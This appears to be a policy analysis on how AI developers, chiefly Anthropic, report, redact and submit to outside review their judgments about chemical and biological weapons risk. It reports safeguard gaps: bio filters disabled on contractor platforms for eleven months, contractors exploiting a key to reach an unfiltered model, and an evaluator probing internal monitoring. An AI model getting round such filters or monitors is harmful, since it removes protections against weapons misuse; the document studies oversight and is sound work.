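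Developers also have to specify which safeguards they turned off for testing. When SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported that OpenAI had disabled the biological filter on the service SecureBio used to access the model. GPT-5.5 beat all the human expert scores on SecureBio's fixed-question tests. A complete report has to cover both the filter and any refusals trained into the model, because they are separate safeguards.

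A report that gives a percentage change in how safeguards perform also needs to give the starting rate. Anthropic announced that harmless elementary questions triggered Claude Fable 5.1's biology filters 85% less often than Fable 5's. R&D World points out that Anthropic published neither the actual rate nor the make-up of the test. The rate could have fallen from 40% to 6%, or from 2% to 0.3%. Rates for harmless questions also don't show how many dangerous requests got through, which is what someone checking a weapons judgment most needs to know.

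### Strong scores without an explanation

In June 2025 Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued that the companies' reports mostly fail to support their conclusions. His main complaint was that the companies usually do not explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate that a model is safe.

His example from OpenAI is the clearest. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have crossed its "High" threshold. It therefore judged o3 to be close to the threshold but below it. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On three of them, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts, and it did so well on the fourth that OpenAI described the test as reaching saturation.

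These scores did not rule the capability out, and at first sight they suggested that o3 had it. OpenAI may have had good reasons to think otherwise, such as evidence that novices could not turn the model's answers into laboratory work. But it did not explain how it got from the scores to the judgment, or what result would have changed its mind, given that scores above those of experts had not.

Stein-Perlman found similar gaps at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help people through the key bottlenecks, but never said whether it thought the model was weaker than an expert or safe despite being stronger. Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion depended on. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable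 than Opus 4, but this does not show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

None of the three companies appears to have replied publicly. The best defence came from a reader of the post, who argued that current tests require little long-term memory or continuous learning, so a model can score very well and still be of limited use in a long project. On this view, a company is right to set very high thresholds. The argument could well hold for biological weapons, which take months of work. But it makes the missing explanation more important, because a company that discounts its own high scores must be relying on other evidence. The same reader agreed that Anthropic should have been more open about its reasoning.

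Reed and colleagues are more sympathetic to the companies. They accept that a developer may have good reasons to weigh all its evidence together instead of following a fixed rule, and that such a process is hard to write down in advance. They suggest that developers publish an indicative set of results that would signal a higher level of risk, which they could revise later if they explained why. OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds internally, so it would mostly need to publish those.

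The system card for Mythos 5.1, which came out 15 months after Stein-Perlman's post, explains much more. Anthropic published the scales its experts used, which run from 0 to 4 for uplift and from 0 to 3 for the feasibility of the resulting plan. It listed the weaknesses that it believed kept the model below CB-2. For its test on RNA sequences, it gave the time and computing limits for the model and the time limit for the human participants. It also admitted that its test of evading DNA synthesis screening may reject valid designs and accept useless ones, and it plans to retire that test.

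Anthropic did not say how many scores of 4 on the uplift scale, or from whom, would put a model over CB-2. A 4 means help comparable to that of a world-leading expert, and Anthropic reported that nobody had yet given a model that score. The card is also inconsistent about which version Anthropic tested. In the summary, Anthropic wrote that it had run all the evaluations on the final version, but two pages later it said that the red teaming and several other scores came from an earlier one. Readers could notice the inconsistency only because Anthropic had published both statements.

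### Checking the verdict on Mythos 5.1

The September 2026 outside review of the Mythos 5.1 verdict shows how much a careful reader can check with a report of this kind. The reviewers used only public evidence and agreed with Anthropic that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2. Their objections concerned the strength of the evidence.

The reviewers observed that the verdict depends mostly on the opinions of specialists who had probed the model. They could say only that there may have been fewer than ten specialists, including only three for chemistry, because Anthropic did not clearly state the total. STREAM would require developers to report the number of graders for a benchmark, but its first version does not cover red teaming.

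The number of specialists matters. If one in ten qualified specialists would find the model as helpful as a world-leading expert, and Anthropic asked nine of them, there would be a 39% chance that none gave it the top score of 4. With three chemists, the chance would be 73%. The absence of a 4 is therefore weak evidence on its own. The specialists' reasons are better evidence, because several of them described the same faults, such as plans that were too optimistic and designs that hardly changed however they worded the request.

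One exercise in the card gives some evidence to the contrary. Anthropic paired five biologists with doctorates with experts in using language models, and gave each pair the task of protecting crops against an engineered fungus. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and a generalist team got the highest mark for innovation. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

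CB-2 is about whether a model can replace scarce specialists, so this result bears directly on the verdict. There are good reasons not to give it too much weight: the task was defensive, there were only five teams, and a specialist in plant disease is not necessarily one of the few world-leading experts the threshold refers to. Anthropic acknowledged that generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise but noted that specialists still caught details the model missed. It did not explain why the near-tie counted for less than the specialists' criticisms.

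#### Three hours or a million tokens

The reviewers also questioned an automated test in which participants study measurements of RNA sequences, predict the results for other sequences and design new ones. Fifty-seven people had taken it, with instructions to spend no more than two to three hours. The model had a graphics processor, two hours to run tools and a limit of one million tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes. The reviewers suspected that this was too little to show what the model could do.

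They compared the resources by cost. A million tokens from Fable 5.1, the same underlying model, cost $50. The reviewers estimated that Anthropic pays scientists in this field the equivalent of $150 to $250 an hour. Two hours at the lower rate cost $300, or 6 times the price of the tokens, and three hours at the higher rate cost $750, or 15 times.

By their own figures, the reviewers understated the imbalance. They estimated it at 2 to 10 times, which is lower at both ends than their prices imply, and they do not explain the difference. People who finished early would cost less, but at $150 an hour the ratio falls to 2 only if someone finished in 40 minutes.

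Equal spending is not necessarily the right standard, however. More tokens help only if the model would have used them well, and Anthropic did not report how much of the allowance the model used. Anthropic also ran the test eight times for up to $400 in total, which is within the range for one person, and one run beat the best human participant at prediction. An attacker could afford eight attempts, though they might not know which was the best.

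Anthropic published results from one version of the test with more resources. It gave the model 24 hours for running tools, two million tokens and eight graded reports from attempts by an older model. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. This supports the reviewers' suspicion, but it doesn't show whether the extra tokens or the old reports caused the improvement. Scores at several token limits, which the reviewers requested, would settle that, and Anthropic could publish them without revealing anything about a pathogen.

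The answer would probably not change the verdict. Anthropic treats success on the RNA test as necessary but not sufficient for CB-2, and the model had already outperformed 90% of the human participants at prediction. A higher score would only confirm that this test can no longer rule the capability out. Underestimating the model would matter much more in the red teaming, where the verdict depends on what a few specialists got from it in a limited time.

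The reviewers thought this kind of evidence would not be enough for stronger models. They wanted Anthropic to recruit more specialists and to develop new automated tests for CB-2, because it had apparently added none since May. They also wanted an outside body to examine the unpublished evidence, because a reader who sees only a specialist's score cannot check whether the model's advice deserved it.

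## What developers publish, what they redact and what outside reviewers see

A developer usually publishes its judgment about weapons risk in a system card when it releases a model. Employees, trustees and outside reviewers may see a version with more of the evidence. Anthropic's published rules on who sees which version leave much of the decision to the company.

### When the verdicts appear

OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest system cards each cover two levels of biological danger. Companies were less consistent in 2025, when Google published its safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late and OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1. Delays matter most for models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, because the developer can't take back the copies if the results show that the model is dangerous.

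Readers can start comparing companies by their scores on shared tests. According to Ho and Berg, the three biological tests that AI companies use most often all have public descriptions, so a company can report its scores on them without revealing how its own tests are designed. Companies' verdicts on risk are harder to compare because each company sets its own thresholds and can change them.

Anthropic publishes its judgments about weapons risk in a system card for each new model and in risk reports. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety policy whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, it publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly available models and their safeguards, and gives an opinion on how much risk remains. It describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic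 releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

The rules are weaker for models that only Anthropic's staff use. Anthropic must include such a model in a risk report only if it adds significantly to the risk from automated research or from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). The same two risks start a 30-day deadline for publishing a separate analysis, and a model's ability to help make a weapon triggers neither requirement. Anthropic may have set the rules this way because fewer people can misuse a model that the public can't reach, but someone could still steal the model. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and had not been through the full set of pre-release tests.

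Anthropic's policy requires every risk report to cover known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not nuclear weapons. Anthropic could therefore comply fully for years without publishing a judgment about nuclear risk.

In the first risk report, published in February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The report has 17 pages on known weapons and 7 on novel ones, compared with 45 on sabotage by AI models.

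For each danger, Anthropic assessed how much risk its models add to the risk rivals' models already pose, and how much risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like its own. The two can differ a lot, because if three companies sell equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say it adds little. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's trustees, as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, must approve the risk report.

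### What Anthropic may redact

Anthropic aims to keep redactions in the public version of a risk report to a minimum. The policy gives four reasons for making one:

- complying with legal obligations, such as export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with other organisations
- protecting intellectual property, including trade secrets, technical details of models and training, and "other confidential business information"
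- protecting public safety by withholding information that someone could exploit to cause harm
- protecting people's privacy

These grounds for redaction include the trade secrets, information hazards and classified material covered in earlier sections, but they are broader. Confidential business information need not meet the legal test for a trade secret. Anthropic can also agree with a partner to keep something confidential, then cite that contract as a reason to redact it. The list isn't exhaustive, so Anthropic can redact for other reasons too.

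Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which accompanied the release of Opus 4, is a redacted version of an internal document. The internal version has more detail on proprietary matters, information that could help attackers, and "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement". Unfinished analysis doesn't fit any of the four reasons for redaction in Anthropic's current policy. A company has some justification for withholding it, since readers may give it too much weight, but staff are also most likely to record their doubts at that stage.

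In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed on its policy page that some of its recent evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company had recorded these limitations in its internal Capability Report. It thought there was little risk that it had badly underestimated the models, and it may have been right, but the limitations would still have mattered to anyone who had relied on the scores before October.

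Since July 2026 Anthropic has had to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version of a risk report. It also aims to give a brief reason for each, though it warns that many will be "very high-level". Anthropic considers that its February report already met this standard. That report's contents page lists an "[Appendix redacted]" between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights. The next appendix starts on the same page. Readers can tell that something is missing but not what it was about. The fictional example in the STREAM reporting standard would be a better model because it labels each blacked-out passage with its subject and length.

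The duty to disclose redactions applies only to risk reports, so Anthropic can omit information from a system card without saying so. The Mythos 5.1 card, for instance, does not clearly state how many specialists probed the model, and it does not flag the omission.

Employees are supposed to provide another check. Anthropic shares the complete risk report with at least 200 of them, who can complain if the public version leaves out too much. Before July it had promised the complete report to all staff with regular security clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made the change because some information important to its risk assessment is too sensitive for a fast-growing company to circulate so widely. This is a sensible precaution against leaks and spies, but it means that fewer people, all chosen by the company, can compare the complete report with the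 public one.

### When an outsider has to review the report

Anthropic says it wants to make outside review of its risk reports a regular practice. Its policy requires review only if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model.

A report is significantly redacted if it omits information that would be important to a reasonable outside safety researcher, so that someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree" with the conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trustees can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

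Under the policy, a model is "highly capable" only if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. The threshold is crossed if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and the automation of research is a plausible cause. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic judged that neither had happened.

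| | Readers can assess the conclusions from the public version | Significantly redacted |
|---|---|---|
| **No model past the AI research threshold** | Review optional | Review optional |
| **A model past the AI research threshold** | Review optional | Review compulsory |

Anthropic could conclude that a new model can replace the rare experts needed to design a novel pathogen, and redact every page of evidence about it. If the model couldn't also automate AI research, Anthropic's policy wouldn't require anyone outside the company to check the report. This seems backward, because outside review would be especially useful for biological evidence. Such evidence is more likely than most to contain details that would help an attacker, so the public can expect to see less of it.

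The test for "significantly redacted" also covers only information that Anthropic wrote down and then removed. If the company left a doubt or a danger out of the report from the start, the report could pass the test while leaving readers as badly informed as a redaction would.

Anthropic's explanation for moving slowly is that "there are no well-established organizations or procedures for this sort of practice". That is largely true, and a rule requiring poor-quality reviews would achieve little. But a company can help to establish such organisations by hiring them. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed to lawmakers that frontier developers should engage outside evaluators and disclose the results. Its own policy requires one regular outside check, roughly once a year, but the reviewer considers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its verdicts were right.

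#### The trustees' power

Anthropic's trustees can fill this gap. They form the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's investors that helps choose its board. Since 29 April 2026 they have been able to request an outside review of all or part of a risk report, even if the report does not meet the two conditions. The review may be public or private. The trustees must also approve the reviewers.

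The trustees didn't use this power for the August 2026 report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thought they should use it next time at the latest. Asking takes little effort, and if the trustees asked every time, nobody could read a request as a sign of alarm.

Anthropic's written rules for a full review require reviewers to have experience with dangerous-capability evaluations and no financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships there. Their organisation's income shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers receive the report with no redactions except those needed to comply with the law or to preserve Anthropic's legal rights. They then say publicly whether they agree with the stated reasons for the redactions, whether the redactions strike a fair balance, and whether any redaction affects a point on which they disagree with the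 company. They mustn't reveal confidential information, but Anthropic can't otherwise restrict what they publish, including complaints about its conduct.

The exception for legal prohibitions would cover classified nuclear findings, so a reviewer without a security clearance could not see them. Reviewers also receive the report late. Anthropic sends it to them within a week of sending it to the board and trustees, who receive it only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and trustees consider the report, which would give an objection more chance of having an effect.

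### Eleven months without the filters

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the report's disclosures about biological safeguards.

Anthropic pays contractors, through outside vendors, to converse with its models and rate the answers. From May 2025, when it released its first model with the stronger protections, until April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic. Roughly 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The vendors were responsible for vetting these people, and many vendors had no screening that could stop even the less skilled attackers CB-1 covers.

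The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so none of the conversations reached the people who review suspicious activity. Anthropic wrote that a would-be attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors during this period, for example as a red teamer.

To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have harmful as well as legitimate uses, but no clear misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of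 the conversations were short.

The conclusion is plausible, but the check was weakest for red teamers, the group that posed the greatest danger. By Anthropic's own account, an attacker could have got in as one. Red teamers are paid to ask dangerous questions, so an impostor's transcripts would have looked like everyone else's. Staff read only 30 of about 378 transcripts in this group. If 35 of those had come from an impostor, a random sample of 30 would have had about a one-in-twenty chance of missing them all, even if staff could recognise an impostor's transcript on sight. Staff could have read the other 348 or so without taking long. The check would also have missed anyone whose questions Sonnet 5 failed to mark.

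The same report describes a smaller incident on the same platforms. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of those it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip.

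#### Correcting the February verdict

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". By then the filters had been off for nine months on its human feedback platforms. The company has since acknowledged that it did not consider these platforms "as a risk surface" in the February report, and in August it raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low.

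Anthropic's opinion of what the models could do had not changed. It had been wrong about the safeguards, and the verdict depended on both. No amount of published test data would have revealed the mistake. Anthropic also admitted that finding this gap made it more likely that there were others it didn't know about. (The August report raised the current rating for misalignment from very low to low as well. That was a separate decision, prompted by incidents in cybersecurity tests.)

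The size of a change from "very low" to "low" is hard to judge. Mowshowitz could not identify a strict Anthropic definition of either term and called the conclusion "kind of vibey". According to its list of corrections, Anthropic fixed the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June because the summary gave alignment risk as "low" and the body gave it as "very low". Even a rough numerical range for each label would help readers understand such changes.

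Few companies publish corrections like this one, and Anthropic deserves credit for it. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the risk reports but changed his mind because the company revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. He added the condition that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

#### The missing incident

To check for omissions, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal documents, message channels and code, and asked it whether the draft report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The model's review, which took 24 minutes and which Anthropic published, described the section on misalignment as candid and largely faithful but made three criticisms. One was that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that the model rated among the most informative about alignment. The review said "the public record is poorer for its absence" and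 suggested that the company could have published a more abstract account.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, the other two would have been worth addressing in more detail. It published the report without an account of the incident.

The incident concerned alignment, not weapons, but the method could also work for judgments about weapons risk. A model can search a company's files for dissenting opinions much faster than an outside reviewer could, and in this case readers learned from its findings that a particular redaction mattered. It is still a weak form of independent review, because Anthropic built the reviewer, chose what it could see and decided whether to publish its findings. A human outsider who had read the same account of the incident could have told the public whether the redaction was reasonable.

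### "Significantly help" becomes "functionally substitute"

Between the two risk reports, Anthropic also changed the definition of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the April 2026 card for Mythos Preview, records the old definition, which covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors make such weapons. Since 26 May, a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise to meet the threshold.

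Anthropic explains the new test in some detail. To meet it, a model must enable a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish. The weapon must be capable of causing a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The team must also be one that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide.

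The new wording has advantages. "Significantly help" is vague, because a good textbook or search engine also significantly helps a team of biologists. Two honest experts could disagree about whether the same model met the old test and have no way to settle it. The new version specifies the team and the missing specialist. It also fixes the comparison at 2023, so the standard doesn't loosen as people get used to each new model.

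The new definition is stricter on Anthropic in one respect because it now includes weapons comparable to COVID-19. In February the company was concerned about weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

But the change in the kind of help required has the opposite effect, and it matters more. A model might let one specialist do the work of ten, or help a competent team solve every problem but one. Either would significantly help a weapons programme, but neither clearly substitutes for the specialist. Mowshowitz thought that replacing scarce expertise was a reasonable main scenario but worried about looking only at that one.

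#### What a published "not crossed" now means

In February Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet provide uplift to well-resourced actors in making novel weapons. The Next Web reports that in August the company said its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic had become much more worried about what its models could do, but someone who read only the verdicts would see "not crossed" both times and might conclude that little had happened.

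Under the old wording, the August models would probably have counted as crossing the threshold, or at least Anthropic could not have ruled it out. "May provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors" is very close to "significantly help threat actors". When Anthropic could not rule out the lower threshold for Opus 4 in 2025, it acted as if the model had crossed it. The old definition's higher bar for damage leaves some doubt.

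The timing gives reason for suspicion. The new threshold took effect on 26 May, two days before the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 came out. Mythos 5, which Anthropic found much harder to judge than its predecessors, followed in June. Anthropic said the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". That may well be true, and a company is likely to notice a flaw in its definition when a model comes close to meeting it. Mowshowitz accepts that companies should sometimes relax their rules, but he argues that the bar should be much higher than it is, especially when a release is pending. He reasons that people in a hurry to launch a product will find reasons why a rule should not apply.

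The effect on safeguards was small at first. Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong biological filters even though the underlying model was below CB-2. But a company can remove protections it added voluntarily, and Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one public model in 2026.

If a model crossed CB-2, Anthropic would also have to identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon, recommend ways to detect and respond to them early, and share these recommendations with policymakers. Its next risk report would have to discuss whether the company met its own recommended standard for such a model, a discussion it can leave out if it judges that the threshold hasn't been crossed. For protection against theft, that standard would probably be close to the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but doesn't promise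 to reach on its own.

Anthropic could avoid most of this confusion by judging the first few models after a change in definition against both the old and new versions. A sentence such as "This model would have crossed our previous threshold but does not cross the new one" would reveal nothing useful to an attacker. Readers could then decide whether the new definition was an improvement.

### What private access adds

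METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show most clearly what an outsider can learn from unpublished material. The reviews cover sabotage and automated research, not weapons, but a review of weapons risk would use the same method.

METR (2026) received the complete text and other materials for its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Opus 4.6. It found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly. The review also covered the redactions, so readers did not have to rely solely on Anthropic's account of them.

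METR then reviewed the section on automated research in the February risk report, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists what it saw. Anthropic provided an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs of faster AI research, the questions from a staff survey, and details of how the company had followed up with participants. METR also had access to five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the earlier sabotage report. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

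METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion. The survey had too few participants, and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which readers of the published summary would have had little chance of noticing. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests.

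A developer's judgment about weapons risk could easily contain this kind of error. For example, a company might ask nine specialists whether a model is as helpful as a world-leading expert, receive eight answers and report nine.

METR published its review on 8 May, more than two months after the report it assessed. By then Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a considerably more capable model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report, and a late review can still improve the next one, but it can't do much to influence a release decision that the company has already made.

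#### Reviewing the biology

SecureBio, which has also tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, reviews biological risk with this kind of access. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* cites SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report as an example of how outside assessors could see all the unpublished data behind a verdict, ask the company follow-up questions and then publish their own conclusions about the risk.

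Under the rules it has set out for its assessments, SecureBio refuses funding that depends on the results, discloses conflicts of interest, chooses its own methods, and controls the analysis and writing of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication to identify confidential business information for SecureBio to redact. OpenAI had a broader role in METR's GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, where its communications and legal staff had to approve the text. A company could still try to describe an embarrassing finding as confidential business information, so it would help if reviewers always said how many redaction requests they had received and accepted.

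For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of chemical or biological risk, although it had given outside organisations a near-final version of the model to examine for other dangers, including those from autonomous behaviour. The reviewers of the public evidence called the omission "highly concerning". They had a good argument, because Anthropic was less confident in its judgment of these risks than in earlier ones, and the judgment depended heavily on the opinions of a few specialists. Anthropic does have regular outside evaluators, and its July 2026 page on voluntary commitments names METR and the British and American government testing bodies. If one of them examined the model's biological abilities without Anthropic saying so, the public missed the benefit of that second opinion.

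#### Four kinds of access

"External review" can mean anything from reading a PDF to working inside the company. The examples so far fall into four groups:

| What the outsider gets | Example | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents only | The review of the Mythos 5.1 verdict | Whether the published evidence supports the conclusion |
| A model with some safeguards switched off | SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 | Whether the developer's scores are too low |
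| The unredacted report, background documents and answers to questions | METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports | Whether the company miscounted, left out or unfairly redacted something |
| Internal systems | A METR staff member's attempts to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring | Whether a safeguard works as the company describes |

Checking a developer's judgment about weapons risk requires access to both the unfiltered model and the company's internal documents. Testing the model can reveal a capability the company missed, but not that two of its five experts disagreed. The full set of internal documents can reveal that disagreement, but a reviewer may need to try the model to tell which side was right. For known weapons, Anthropic depends on its filters to keep the risk low, so someone also needs to test the safeguards.

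Mowshowitz reports that the METR staff member who attacked the monitoring found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those the company already knew about. This is limited reassurance, because it means the known weaknesses were worse than the new ones.

Private access works only if the reviewer asks about the right things. Anthropic's staff had not thought about the contractor platforms when they wrote the February report, so a reviewer could have read the complete version without learning that the biological filters didn't run on some traffic. The few contractors who obtained a key in 2026, for example, could use Mythos Preview with no biological filter running. Asking whether the filters ran on all traffic might have uncovered the gap. Reviewers should ask for a list of exceptions to every safeguard and then test a few of them.

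### Telling rivals and talking to evaluators

Companies can also share their findings with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers provide a framework for this, allowing other developers to see detailed methods and threat models that the public can't. A rival is often the best audience for a technical warning because it can check its own systems for the same problem right away. For instance, other developers also pay contractors to converse with their models and could have made the same mistake with their filters.

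Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would check for similar gaps. According to The Next Web, no other developer had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Some may have checked and found nothing, or fixed a problem quietly. A private message through the Forum would have been enough to prompt the checks, but only public disclosure allows customers and governments to ask each company whether it checked.

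Sharing within the industry is also a poor substitute for outside review because rivals have little reason to expose a verdict that understates a model's weapons risk. They all want to release models, and they all suffer if the public becomes alarmed. And a company that criticised a competitor's verdict would look as if it were trying to win customers.

Employees are often the only people who know which questions an evaluator should ask. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to more than one possible recipient. The company promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. These protections do not clearly allow an employee to show an evaluator a confidential document. Anthropic expects to spend "some time" answering reviewers' questions,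 which leaves the company to decide who answers and how fully.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, but Korbak saw talking to METR as part of his job.

Both positions have some merit. A company gives evaluators access to unreleased models and internal documents only because it trusts that the material will stay within agreed limits. If employees decide for themselves what to pass on, the company may give evaluators less. But if employees can lose their jobs over how they answer a question, the careful ones will send every answer through the legal department, and evaluators will hear only what the company has approved.

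A written agreement could prevent many such disputes. Before a review starts, the company and the evaluator could name the employees who may speak freely, list the few subjects they must avoid, and choose a person to settle doubtful cases within a day or two. The evaluator should be able to pick some of the employees, including at least one who disagreed with the verdict. If the company refuses, the evaluator can say so in its report.

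## What governments are shown before release and what they make public

An outside evaluator that disagrees with a developer's judgment can say so if its contract allows. A government can also hold back the model, and it employs many of the leading weapons experts. How much these experts can do depends on what the developer gives them.

A developer can give a government the model itself, so that the government's specialists can run their own tests. It can also share its findings, which may include results those tests would not reveal, such as those of a human trial that took months to organise. Or it may only tell the government what it has decided, for example that a model has crossed CB-1 and will go on sale next week with filters. Health and security agencies then have time to prepare, but they cannot judge whether the decision was right.

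Officials can respond by advising the company, restricting the model or publishing what they know. A company can ignore private advice without anyone else finding out. Outsiders usually notice a restriction but may never learn the reason for it. Only publication lets outsiders check both the company's work and the government's.

### From a reporting duty to voluntary tests

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to tell the government when they trained a very large model and to share the results of their safety tests, including any on help with biological weapons. The order set the size threshold by the amount of computation used in training, with a much lower limit for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article about later testing agreements, instead puts the threshold at roughly a trillion parameters,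 the adjustable numbers inside a model. The reports went to officials, not the public, so readers of system cards gained nothing directly, but a company with alarming results had to show them to someone outside. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements to give the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. That November the institute and its British counterpart published a joint report on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested on biology and other subjects before its release. The agreements stayed in effect after the 2023 executive order ended, but they did not replace the order's requirement that developers report their findings to the government.

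In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also signed testing agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first, and reports that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing on renegotiated terms. The three companies agreed to provide versions of their models with few or no safeguards, which testers need in order to measure what a model can do.

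An interagency group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS, runs the tests under CAISI's supervision. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The group focuses on demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are not on that list, although the Energy Department includes the NNSA, which ran the classified tests of Claude.

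On paper this is a strong team for judging weapons risk, and few companies could assemble one like it, but the public knows little about what it does. The government did not disclose the details of the agreements, the benchmarks TRAINS would use, or what would happen to a model that did worryingly well on them. Not every large developer had joined, either. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that in late June the White House was still pressing Meta to sign.

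### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Much of it is about defending government networks. Section 3, which covers the most capable AI models, gave officials 60 days to set up a secret test and a procedure for using it.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities. Officials also had to choose the score or other threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director and several others. Officials can share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order has no provision for publishing them.

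The procedure is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Trump also specified that this section does not authorize compulsory licensing or a requirement for government approval before release.

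The early access is weaker than "30 days" suggests. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could comply by offering only a few days. The period ends when the model goes to its first outside partners, so a model used only by the developer's own staff might never enter the process. The order also does not specify whether the nondisclosure conditions cover test results as well as the company's secrets. If they do, officials could discover a danger and have no right to publish it, much like METR under its terms with OpenAI.

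The biggest gap is that the benchmark measures only hacking. The order does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it creates no test, threshold or designation for them. A model could give excellent advice on pathogens and never become a covered frontier model if it were mediocre at hacking. General-purpose models tend to improve at many things together, so most of those that worry biologists will probably qualify anyway. Officials would then receive these models because of their hacking skills, and any testing of their biological capabilities would depend on the separate agreements with CAISI.

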